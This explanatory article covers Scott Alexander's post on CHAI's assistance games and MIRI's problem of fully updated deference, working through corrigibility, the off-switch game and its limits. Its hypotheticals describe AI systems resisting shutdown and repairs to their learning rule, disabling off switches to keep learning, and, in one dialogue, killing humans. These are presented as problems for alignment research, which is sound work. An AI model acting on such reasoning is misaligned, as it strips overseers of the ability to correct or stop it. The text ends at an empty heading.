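# Scott Alexander on Assistance Games and the Problem of Fully Updated Deference

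## The post and the proposal it examines

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) is a post on Astral Codex Ten, the essayist Scott Alexander's blog. It covers a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Alexander published it on 3 October 2022 in a series called "Machine Alignment Monday", and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a reading two days later. He wrote it to explain one article, *Problem of fully updated deference*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues against a proposal from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The post ends with an exchange between the best-known figure on each side, in which Stuart Russell of CHAI objects to parts of Alexander's account and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replies.

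Alexander writes as an outsider. He says he struggled with the MIRI article for a long time before it made sense to him, and when he returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, he said he was not really qualified to write about alignment.

Russell is a prominent insider in AI. He is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and, according to a Quanta Magazine profile, the lead author of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He leads CHAI, which dates from 2016 and aims for AI systems that humans can keep under control even when they match or exceed human decision-making (CHAI, 2022).

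Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, it originally planned to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such an AI with human values was a problem in its own right, and most of the research shifted to that problem. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved it.

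### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Alexander starts from two ways in which an AI project could turn out well. Its makers could build an AI whose goals are so good that nobody would ever need to stop or redirect it, which he calls a sovereign AI. Or they could build a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off even when its goals are wrong. ("Corrigible" is an old relative of "correctable".)

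A sovereign AI would treat a command as evidence of what people want, and would do what they want. It hardly matters whether such an AI would let its owner destroy it, since by assumption the owner has no reason to try. But Alexander thinks nobody realistically expects to build a sovereign on the first attempt, or even the thousandth. Corrigibility matters most when an AI is flawed, because it makes failed attempts survivable. Engineers can notice the flaw, switch the AI off and build a better one, perhaps ten thousand times over.

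Machines designed in the usual way have a reason not to cooperate. Theorists often model an AI as having a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Russell writes in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that utility in this technical sense covers the desirability of "anything from pizza to paradise". In Alexander's example, an AI has the fixed goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and its owner then decides that staples would be better.

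In an example with invented numbers, the machine will make a million paperclips if left alone. If it lets its owner reprogram it, it will have made a thousand paperclips by then and will go on to make a million staples. Its utility function counts only paperclips, so the first future scores 1,000,000 and the second scores 1,000. Any method of preventing the reprogramming therefore leads to a higher score, as long as it reduces the machine's output by fewer than 999,000 paperclips.

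Explaining the mistake to the machine doesn't help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function $U$ and learns that its programmers had meant to give it a different one, $U^*$. The agent still uses $U$ to evaluate the change to $U^*$, and by that measure the change is bad. It may even have reason to act as if it were maximising $U^*$ until it is too powerful for anyone to correct.

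The same paper has the definition of corrigibility that later writers took up. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and at the least:

1. it tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. it does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. it tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage;
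4. it preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, which includes building only new agents that are corrigible too.

This requires much more than a working off switch. A machine that always obeyed the button but was very good at talking people out of pressing it would fail. Alexander uses the term more loosely, mostly to mean the first condition.

### From the envelope to the human's head

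If a fixed utility function causes the resistance, one could try leaving the AI uncertain about its utility function. In Alexander's example, the owner tells the AI that an envelope locked in a safe deposit box contains the owner's utility function, and that the AI's job is to maximise that function without seeing it. The AI guesses that the function is probably "paperclips" and makes some. When the owner says the guess is wrong, the AI stops. If the owner adds that the function is "staples", the AI switches to making staples.

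The AI's goal is always to maximise the thing in the envelope, but its estimate of what that thing is can change. The owner's change of mind was an obstacle for the paperclip machine in the earlier example. Here, the owner's words give the AI information about its own goal, because the owner has read the paper in the envelope. Alexander calls this the "moral uncertainty" approach to alignment.

A real owner would have trouble writing the paper, though, and Russell's version addresses that problem. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he attacks what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. That worked in laboratories and in chess. In the real world, he argues, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed objective will take steps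 against anyone who might interfere. He had not softened by October 2026, when he called machines that are perfectly aligned with people an unattainable goal in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

Russell set out his alternative in *Human Compatible* (2019), as three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
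2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what humans do.

In an assistance game, the goal is in the human's head rather than in an envelope, so nobody has to write it down. The AI has to infer it from the human's behaviour.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward, such as the score in a video game, and learns which actions bring more of it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng, the system instead observes a person's actions and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Alexander describes this as going from actions back to goals.

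Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that plain IRL has two flaws as a way to build a helpful machine. The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer a strong desire for coffee and may adopt that desire as its own, when its goal should be for the human to get coffee. The second is that IRL treats the human as an expert who acts efficiently while the robot only watches. A robot would learn more from someone who explains the steps and shows where the spare beans are than from someone who quickly makes one cup, and it would learn more still by asking questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

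### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled the whole situation as a game played by a human and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Russell and others now mostly call it an "assistance game".

Much of the machinery is standard. The game has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once both have acted, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The unusual ingredient is a parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the human wants. In each round both players receive the reward

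$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot. It is one number, and both players get it.

Before the first round, the game draws the starting state and $\theta$ from a probability distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. After that, both players see the state and each other's actions. The robot can base its actions only on this history, so it never sees the score. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives each possible $\theta$ before it has any evidence, and updates those probabilities as it watches the human.

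This matches Russell's principles because the reward belongs to the human, $\theta$ is hidden from the robot, and the evidence comes from the human's actions.

An example from the same paper shows how the game works. The number $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. A human with $\theta = 0$ cares only about staples, and one with $\theta = 1$ cares only about paperclips. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot then moves once and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely.

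Suppose the robot knows that the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. After seeing the human's move, the robot does best by acting as though $\theta$ were the average of the values it still considers possible. The last three columns give the reward the robot expects from the items it makes itself.

| The human makes | Robot's average guess for $\theta$ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
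|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1/6 | **75** | 50 | 15 |
| one of each | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | **75** |

Acting on the average is correct in this case only because the robot will learn nothing more. Russell points out in his essay that when more evidence might arrive, a machine can't simply replace its uncertainty with an average, because it may do better to learn more before acting.

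The example also shows why the human would teach the robot. When $\theta = 0.49$, the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would infer a strong preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The human's incentive to teach and the robot's incentive to learn both follow from the shared reward, without anyone programming them in.

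It also means that the robot can't interpret an action without some idea of the human's strategy. If a person chooses "one of each" to teach the robot, $\theta$ could be anywhere in a range around one half, but if they are ignoring the robot, the same choice means $\theta$ is exactly one half. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence on the human's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

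Ten years on, researchers are still studying these games, and on a larger scale. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes most earlier work as limited to about ten possible values of $\theta$ or fewer, in toy worlds with goals such as collecting lemons, while its own building task has roughly $10^{400}$ possible values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. In the long run, these algorithms guarantee about 63% of what the best joint strategy would achieve, and the paper also proves that any better guarantee is computationally intractable.

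### The babysitting robot

Alexander's own illustration needs no algebra. A babysitting robot has instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays. This Saturday the park is on fire. The mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go, and the children struggle to get away. A robot with a fixed goal goes to the park anyway, because it is Saturday. (Nobody would really build a babysitter like this, as Alexander says.)

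The robot could instead have the goal of maximising the mother's utility function, which it doesn't know but can learn about. It would watch her at the door, conclude that she probably doesn't want the children in the park, and stay at home.

Some made-up figures show what happens inside that "concludes". Say the robot starts out 95% sure that the mother wants the outing. A wanted outing is worth +10 to her and an unwanted one −100, so going has an expected value of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$. Staying at home is worth 0, and the robot heads for the door. Then the mother blocks it. Suppose the robot's model of mothers is that one who wanted the outing would do this one time in a thousand, and one who didn't would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the outing becomes

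$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.037.$$

Going now has an expected value of about −96. The robot stays in without knowing anything about the fire.

The result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure. If the robot assumed that mothers scream at the door just as often when they are happy with the plan, her screaming would leave it 95% sure, and it would push past her, believing that this served her utility function.

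The babysitter is an easy case because the robot had a sensible picture of the mother and was missing one fact, and she only wanted to stop a trip to the park. The case is harder if the AI is far more capable than a babysitter, its picture of what people want is wrong in a way its makers didn't foresee, and they now want to stop the AI itself. Russell and his colleagues have a small formal model, the off-switch game, in which uncertainty about its goal gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. MIRI replies that a machine which expects to learn the rest of its goal by observation has a better option than shutting down, and Soares and colleagues had doubted as early as 2015 that uncertainty about goals would be enough. Alexander takes up this disagreement, asking whether an AI built to learn what people want would let them switch it off when it has its goal wrong.

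## Why an uncertain AI would let itself be switched off

Most goals give a machine a reason to protect its off switch, since, as Russell likes to put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Their game is an assistance game cut down to a single round. The robot has one action in mind and three possible moves:

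1. It can act at once, by disabling the off switch or getting round the human in some other way.
2. It can ask first. It announces the action and waits, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off.

If the action goes ahead, both players receive $U_a$, the action's value to the human, which may be negative. If the robot is switched off, both receive 0. The human knows $U_a$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

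Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3, and that the human is rational, meaning they allow good actions and stop bad ones.

| The robot's move | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −15 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| asks first | 10 | 0 | **7** |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

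The incentive to ask, $\Delta$, is the expected payoff of asking minus that of the better of the other two moves. Here it is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, which is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents (0.3 × 15).

The numbers don't matter much. With a rational human, asking always yields whichever is larger, $U_a$ or 0. Acting yields $U_a$ and switching off yields 0, so neither can do better than asking, whatever $U_a$ turns out to be. Taking averages over the robot's beliefs,

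$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0) \ge 0.$$

Asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad (Theorem 1 of the paper).

The theorem applies even to a very confident robot, but such a robot has only a small incentive to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which an assistant called Rob considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. Neth then shifts the range to −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. Now booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the incentive has fallen from 8 to 0.5, and it would be zero if Rob were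 certain. Russell described the result the same way in his reply to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, saying that the AI announces its action and waits, unless it already knows what the human will decide, in which case it is indifferent between asking and not asking.

The robot gains by waiting for a rational human because the human switches it off exactly when its action would do harm. In the first example, this happens 30% of the time, and waiting is worth 7. If lightning instead disabled the waiting robot 30% of the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, and the robot would do better to act at once.

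Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. According to the theorem, someone who can get free information before making a choice should expect to choose at least as well as they would without it. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's answer whether $U_a$ is positive or negative, which it wouldn't find out if it acted on its average estimate of 2.5.

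Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that an AI would meet these conditions. Designers might want an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes prefer to avoid evidence because it could mislead them. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sensible AI would allow for some chance of getting it wrong, and Neth argues that this can make it rational to turn down free information. The AI is then no longer guaranteed to ask, though one that almost always updates correctly might still almost always ask.

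### Paperclips, staples and the lunge for the switch

Alexander's version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten has an AI with three theories about what humans want, all equally likely: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It settles on blue paperclips and starts making them. Its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence that blue paperclips were wrong, and Alexander lists five things the AI could do next:

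1. keep making blue paperclips anyway;
2. switch to red paperclips;
3. switch to yellow staples;
4. make half of each;
5. let the programmer switch it off, and leave the next step to the humans.

Carrying on with blue paperclips would be stupid. Alexander assumes that people who want one of the remaining products place no value on the other. If the best possible outcome scores 1, red paperclips have an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, so their expected score is 0.5. The same is true of yellow staples. Making half of each scores 0.5 for certain.

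If the AI lets itself be switched off, the humans will go on to pursue what they really want. Alexander allows that this might score less than 1 by the AI's measure, because even the AI's complete picture of human wants might be slightly wrong. If it scored 0.6, that would still be better than 0.5, so the AI should accept the shutdown.

The bar falls as the number of theories grows. With $n$ equally likely and incompatible theories, any guess or mixture is worth $1/n$, so shutdown wins with a score above 0.1 if there are ten theories, and above 0.01 if there are a hundred. Alexander imagines a million things that people could want and puts the bar at 0.001%. (It should be 0.0001%, which only helps his point.)

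But this argument depends on the theories being equally likely. If the AI gives one theory a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest over a million others, it can act on that theory and expect a value of 0.7, which is better than shutdown at 0.6. Shutdown has to be worth more than the probability of the AI's best guess, and a long list of theories lowers that probability only if none of them stands out. Shutdown has to be worth even more if the theories partly agree, because the AI can then make something that satisfies several of them at once.

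Deference is also harder to get in Alexander's story than in the formal game. In the game, the robot decides whether to ask before it sees any reaction, and it has only one action to propose, so it has nothing else to try after a "no". Alexander's AI decides whether to give in after it sees the reaction, with other products still available. Theorem 1 doesn't cover that choice, so he needs the extra assumption about how well the humans would do afterwards. MIRI's objection adds a sixth option to his list, in which the AI refuses to shut down and keeps learning.

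### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes veto good actions and approve bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of asking a human who gives the wrong answer with some probability. Call that probability $\varepsilon$. In the example with +10 and −15, asking is now worth

$$0.7 \times (1-\varepsilon) \times 10 - 0.3 \times \varepsilon \times 15 = 7 - 11.5\,\varepsilon.$$

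Acting at once is still worth 2.5, so the robot should ask as long as the human is wrong less than about 39% of the time. A robot this uncertain has reason to defer even to a rather unreliable person.

Neth calculates that the confident version of Rob tolerates far fewer errors, and should book without asking once more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong, or roughly one in 80. A bad microphone could cause that many errors, and so could Alice, if she lies or is mistaken about what she wants. Designers could try to make Rob ignore the possibility of wrong answers, but an AI needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, and that includes the fact that people give misleading answers.

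This seems to contradict Good's theorem, since Rob still meets all its conditions and so should welcome free information. Neth explains that deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers must obey the answer instead of making up its own mind after hearing it. Suppose the error rate is 2% and Alice says no. Rob is then about 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel. But on Rob's figures, a hotel she dislikes has an average value of -5 to her, while one she likes is worth 45, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob would therefore welcome Alice's answer but book the hotel anyway.

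Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied human error, using a human who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake. This human allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U_a/\beta)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. At $\beta = 1$, the human lets through an action worth −3 about 5% of the time, and one worth −0.1 almost half the time. If the robot's beliefs about $U_a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Theorem 2 gives the incentive to ask as

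$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The slope $\pi'$ measures how quickly the human's approval rises as the action gets better, so $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]$ is large when the robot is unsure and the human's approval tracks the action's value. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. The robot consults the human if its uncertainty, weighted by the human's reliability, exceeds that loss.

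Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so they write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. That seems right, but the formula depends on the robot's own estimates of its uncertainty and the human's judgement. An AI that thought its programmers had no better judgement than toddlers would have the same reason to keep the switch away from them.

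Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra doubt makes the robot ask more and achieve less, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

Designers can easily build an AI with too little doubt by accident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons, using one of four methods, and then chose whether to act, defer or do nothing. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, which is how the paper characterises an ordinary neural network, never deferred. Robots using the other three methods, which kept track of uncertainty, sometimes deferred, and their decisions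 were similar across methods. The AI itself therefore has to represent its doubt about what people want and use it when making decisions, even if its designers already know it could be wrong.

### When asking has a price

The examples so far have assumed that asking has no downside. In practice, someone has to stop and think about the answer while the robot waits. In the example with +10 and −15, if that effort and delay lower the value of asking by 5, from 7 to 2, the robot does better to act at once for 2.5. For the confident Rob, any reduction above 0.5 makes asking worse than acting at once.

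Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game require human feedback to carry no penalty for the AI, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI with no uncertainty left loses nothing by deferring to a rational human if asking carries no penalty, but that deferring is never its best move if asking carries even a small one.

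People would want some of this, because an assistant that asked permission for every trivial step would be useless. But the AI now decides which questions are worth the human's time, using the same estimates that the human might need to correct.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the AI has no private information. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, drop this assumption and keep the other conditions favourable: the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, and both players want the same thing. Even so, the AI sometimes does best by not asking the human.

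In their File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

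| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The human can't see the code, so they decide by the average payoff, saying no on version 1.0, where it is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair gets nothing half the time and an average of 2 the other half, so the policy is worth 1.

Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any question is about modern code, and says yes only on version 2.0. The payoffs in the four equally likely cases are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4.

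The assistant can solve this problem by saying which code it has. The human would then run the code only when it matched the system, for an average of 2, and the assistant could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But partial communication can make an AI defer less. In some games they construct, an AI that always asks would hardly ever ask if it had one more possible message.

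Giving the human better information can also make the assistant ask less often. Consider a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If the human can see the full version number, the best policy has an average payoff of 4/3, and the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. The human's extra knowledge makes a better division of labour possible, and that division happens to involve fewer questions.

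Measured by the payoff in these games, the human is better off when the AI doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because a model's payoff may leave out some of what people care about. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete payoff could do harm that the model doesn't include.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. Nayebi's AI maximises a weighted sum of five scores. One of them gives +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and it carries so much weight that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. In the one-round game, this AI always asks, however the information is divided and however often the human is wrong, so in the toddler's car it would wait for the toddler's answer. Nayebi also proves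 that an AI can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. The guarantee that people benefit on balance depends partly on a vigilant human, who switches the AI off whenever their evidence favours doing so.

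## Why the AI may stop deferring once it expects to learn enough

MIRI's sixth option is for the AI to refuse the shutdown, gather evidence about its goal until more isn't worth gathering, and then pursue whatever goal it has arrived at. An AI that has gathered all the evidence it considers worthwhile is "fully updated". It has nothing more to learn from people, so it has no reason to defer to them. MIRI's article calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The problem arises well before the AI finishes learning, because an AI that expects to reach that stage already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

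In Alexander's example, the AI has ruled out blue paperclips and thinks red paperclips and yellow staples are equally likely. Guessing scores 0.5 and shutdown scores 0.6, where the best possible outcome scores 1. Suppose the effort and delay of finding out which product people want would lower the score by 0.05. The AI could then make the right product and score 0.95.

A long list of theories strengthened the case for shutdown because it made guessing worse. It weakens the sixth option much less, since an AI that learns which theory is right doesn't have to guess. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to tell a million theories apart, and shutdown would be better only if asking them reduced the payoff by more than 0.4 in total, or 0.02 per question.

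In general, let $p_i$ be the probability the AI gives to theory $i$. Let $a_i$ be the score of the best outcome the AI could bring about if it knew that theory $i$ was right, and $h_i$ the score of what people would bring about after a shutdown if theory $i$ was right, both measured by theory $i$. Let $m$ be the most the AI can expect if it acts without learning more. With only the original five options, it accepts shutdown when

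$$\sum_i p_i h_i > m.$$

If it can also learn first, at a cost of $c$, shutdown has to pass a second test:

$$\sum_i p_i h_i > \sum_i p_i a_i - c.$$

When there are many conflicting theories, $m$ is small and the first condition is easy to meet. The second condition is hard to meet if the AI is much more capable than people, because $a_i$ is then well above $h_i$ for every theory. Only a high cost of learning would offset that gap.

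### Red paperclips

The AI makes this comparison using its own theories of what people want. If one of those theories is correct and the AI settles on it, the sixth option may turn out well for everyone. Alexander's dialogue on Astral Codex Ten is about an AI whose theories are all bad.

This AI cares about people's favourite colour and about paperclips. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in that colour, and its best guess is blue. The humans try to shut it down and tell it that it should want this too, because they will fill the universe with good things, many in their favourite colour, and the AI cares more about getting the colour right than about paperclips. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, so it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

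The humans' only advantage over the AI was knowing the colour, and they lost it by answering the question. Alexander admits that such an outrageous goal might feel like cheating, but he says the same considerations apply to a goal that is wrong by 1% or 0.1%. He is right about the incentive to resist, but that doesn't settle how much harm a small error would do.

### Why it would resist now

When the programmer reaches for the switch, the AI has learned nothing more about red and yellow, but it can already compare 0.95 with 0.6. It doesn't yet know which product it will make, but it knows it will make the one it then believes is right, and shutdown would prevent that.

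MIRI's article supports this with a general fact about probability: a rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If you are sure that tomorrow's forecast will convince you it's going to rain, you should be convinced already. Similarly, if people can predict that the AI will want to run things without them once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too, and will behave accordingly from the start.

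The AI would also resist repairs to its learning rule, meaning its prior over human utility functions and the way it updates that prior on human behaviour. Suppose the programmers in the dialogue notice that their rule can only lead to some colour of paperclip, and want to replace it with one that could also lead to parks and hospitals. The AI would judge the repair by the goals that its present rule leads to. By that measure, parks and hospitals in the right colour might score 0.6, and red paperclips 0.95. The LessWrong post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* compares this to how an agent with a known utility function opposes changes to it. Yudkowsky says in his reply to Alexander that if the programmers had missed a line of code, the AI would not let them put it back.

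### Could the AI believe it has nothing left to learn?

The problem arises because the AI expects to learn more, so designers could try to build one that believes it can't. MIRI's article rejects this fix because it removes the AI's reasons for accepting shutdown. The AI accepted shutdown because it believed that people would achieve good results under whichever theory was right, and because it couldn't achieve good results under all the theories at once.

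If an AI believes that people would make red things when red is right and yellow things when yellow is right, it must also believe that it could find out which colour is right by watching them.

Suppose instead that people would do the same thing whichever theory was right, so the AI couldn't learn which is right by watching them. It would then have a reason to defer only if what they do scores well under every theory. Say it scores 0.6 under both. The AI could do the same thing itself and get 0.6 without knowing which theory is right, and could probably do better if it is more capable than people, so it no longer needs them.

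A third possibility is to give the AI doubts that are unrelated to human behaviour and that no observation could settle. Such an AI would have no reason to think that people know better. It would act on the average of its remaining theories, and so behave like a machine with a fixed goal.

### Why the AI wouldn't take the hint

MIRI would like the AI to share its programmers' reasoning. The programmers try to shut the AI down because they think it will end up with the wrong goal even after it has learned everything it can. If the AI believed this about itself, it would want to be shut down too.

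When people reach for the switch, Alexander's AI treats this as just one more observation and uses it to rule out blue paperclips. It then concludes again that acting on its updated beliefs is best, because decision-making systems generally do. Neth's hotel-booking assistant likewise took Alice's "no" into account and booked the room anyway. To give in, an AI would have to believe that its conclusions were still wrong even after it had accounted for people thinking they were wrong, and that people would do better.

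Nobody knows how to build that belief into an AI without the AI reasoning its way out of it. MIRI's article suggests one lead, a puzzle from decision theory called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Knowing this doesn't help, because his prediction already accounts for it. Some non-standard decision theories can represent this situation, and the article suggests that something similar might represent an AI's belief that its own reasoning will go wrong, though it doesn't offer a design.

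### When learning first gains nothing

The sixth option seems to contradict the off-switch theorem, under which asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. In the example from that game, the action was worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 otherwise, so asking was worth 7. Suppose the robot disables the switch, learns exactly what the action is worth, and then decides. It goes ahead in the good case and stops in the bad one, just as the human would have told it to, so on average it gets 7 minus whatever value it loses by learning, which is less than it would have got by asking.

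MIRI's objection therefore applies only if something goes wrong, such as human error. If the human gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is worth about 6.4, and the robot does better to disable the switch and learn for itself as long as doing so uses up less than about 0.6 in value.

The other possibility is that the AI has the wrong goal. Suppose the human never errs, but the AI's measure of what she wants disagrees with her on 5% of actions. To the AI, she looks just like someone who is wrong 5% of the time. In Alexander's example, too, someone who shared the AI's measure and knew the AI would reach 0.95 if left running would not shut it down for 0.6, so either the person at the switch or the AI is making a mistake.

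When an AI and a person disagree, the AI's resistance helps the person if the person is mistaken, as with the toddler in the self-driving car, but could be disastrous if the AI is mistaken. The AI does the same calculation in both cases and always concludes that the person is mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this. They end the off-switch paper with the caveat that, in their model, the robot learns about its objective only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it could, and then decide whether to act, which is very close to MIRI's sixth option. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this caveat that deference is "hostage to the information architecture". A real AI would have plenty of other sources of information, including everything people have written about what they want.

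### Russell and Yudkowsky on harmless observation

In his replies to Alexander, Russell fits the sixth option into the off-switch game by treating it as a proposed action, "do nothing, keep observing". If observing might do harm, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the AI can't be certain that people would allow it, so it should ask. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell doesn't see what the problem is. More generally, he expects an AI that still has something to learn to choose cautious actions, ask permission and observe more.

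This deals with the observing, but the sixth option also includes what the AI does afterwards, when people can no longer stop it. All of the 0.95 comes from that later stage. The AI could ask again before acting, and it would have a reason to while people still know things it needs to know.

Yudkowsky replies that this reason to defer runs out when the AI stops exploring, which it does once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. This can happen well before it is certain. For example, suppose it is 90% sure that people want red paperclips. Settling the question could raise its expected score by at most 0.1, from 0.9 to 1. If every way of settling it, including asking, would lower the score by more than that, the AI makes red paperclips while still 10% unsure. It has no reason to choose shutdown, which scores only 0.6. Yudkowsky adds that the AI can foresee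 all this and will defend itself in the meantime.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling problem, but agrees that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is more to learn about it. That could be a long time, and the AI might ask people a great many questions. But an AI can consult people constantly and still refuse to let them switch it off. Russell's argument is a good reason to expect the AI to ask questions, but unless the AI trusts people's judgement about when to switch it off, the argument is not a good reason to expect it to accept shutdown.

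### What people do after the shutdown

A reader's comment under MIRI's article disputes the low value that the argument gives to shutdown. The commenter thinks people would probably carry on with a better AI, quite possibly a repaired version of the same one, while the article seems to be based on their carrying on without help. Suppose the AI expects a repaired version to find and make the right product with a total loss of 0.03, including the loss from delay. Shutdown is then worth 0.97, which is better than 0.95.

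The comment's argument works if the AI expects its successor to want the same things, which would be reasonable if the fault was an ordinary bug or a gap in its knowledge. But if people are replacing a bad learning rule, the successor will pursue a different goal, and more effectively than unaided humans would. The paperclip AI might then prefer to leave the universe to the humans rather than to the successor. So the comment strengthens the case for deference when an AI is roughly right about what people want, but strengthens it least for the AIs that people most need to switch off.

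The same reader points out that people may want a button that turns the AI off regardless of what it thinks. Such a button would avoid the argument, as long as the AI could not access the button.

### MIRI's account in 2025

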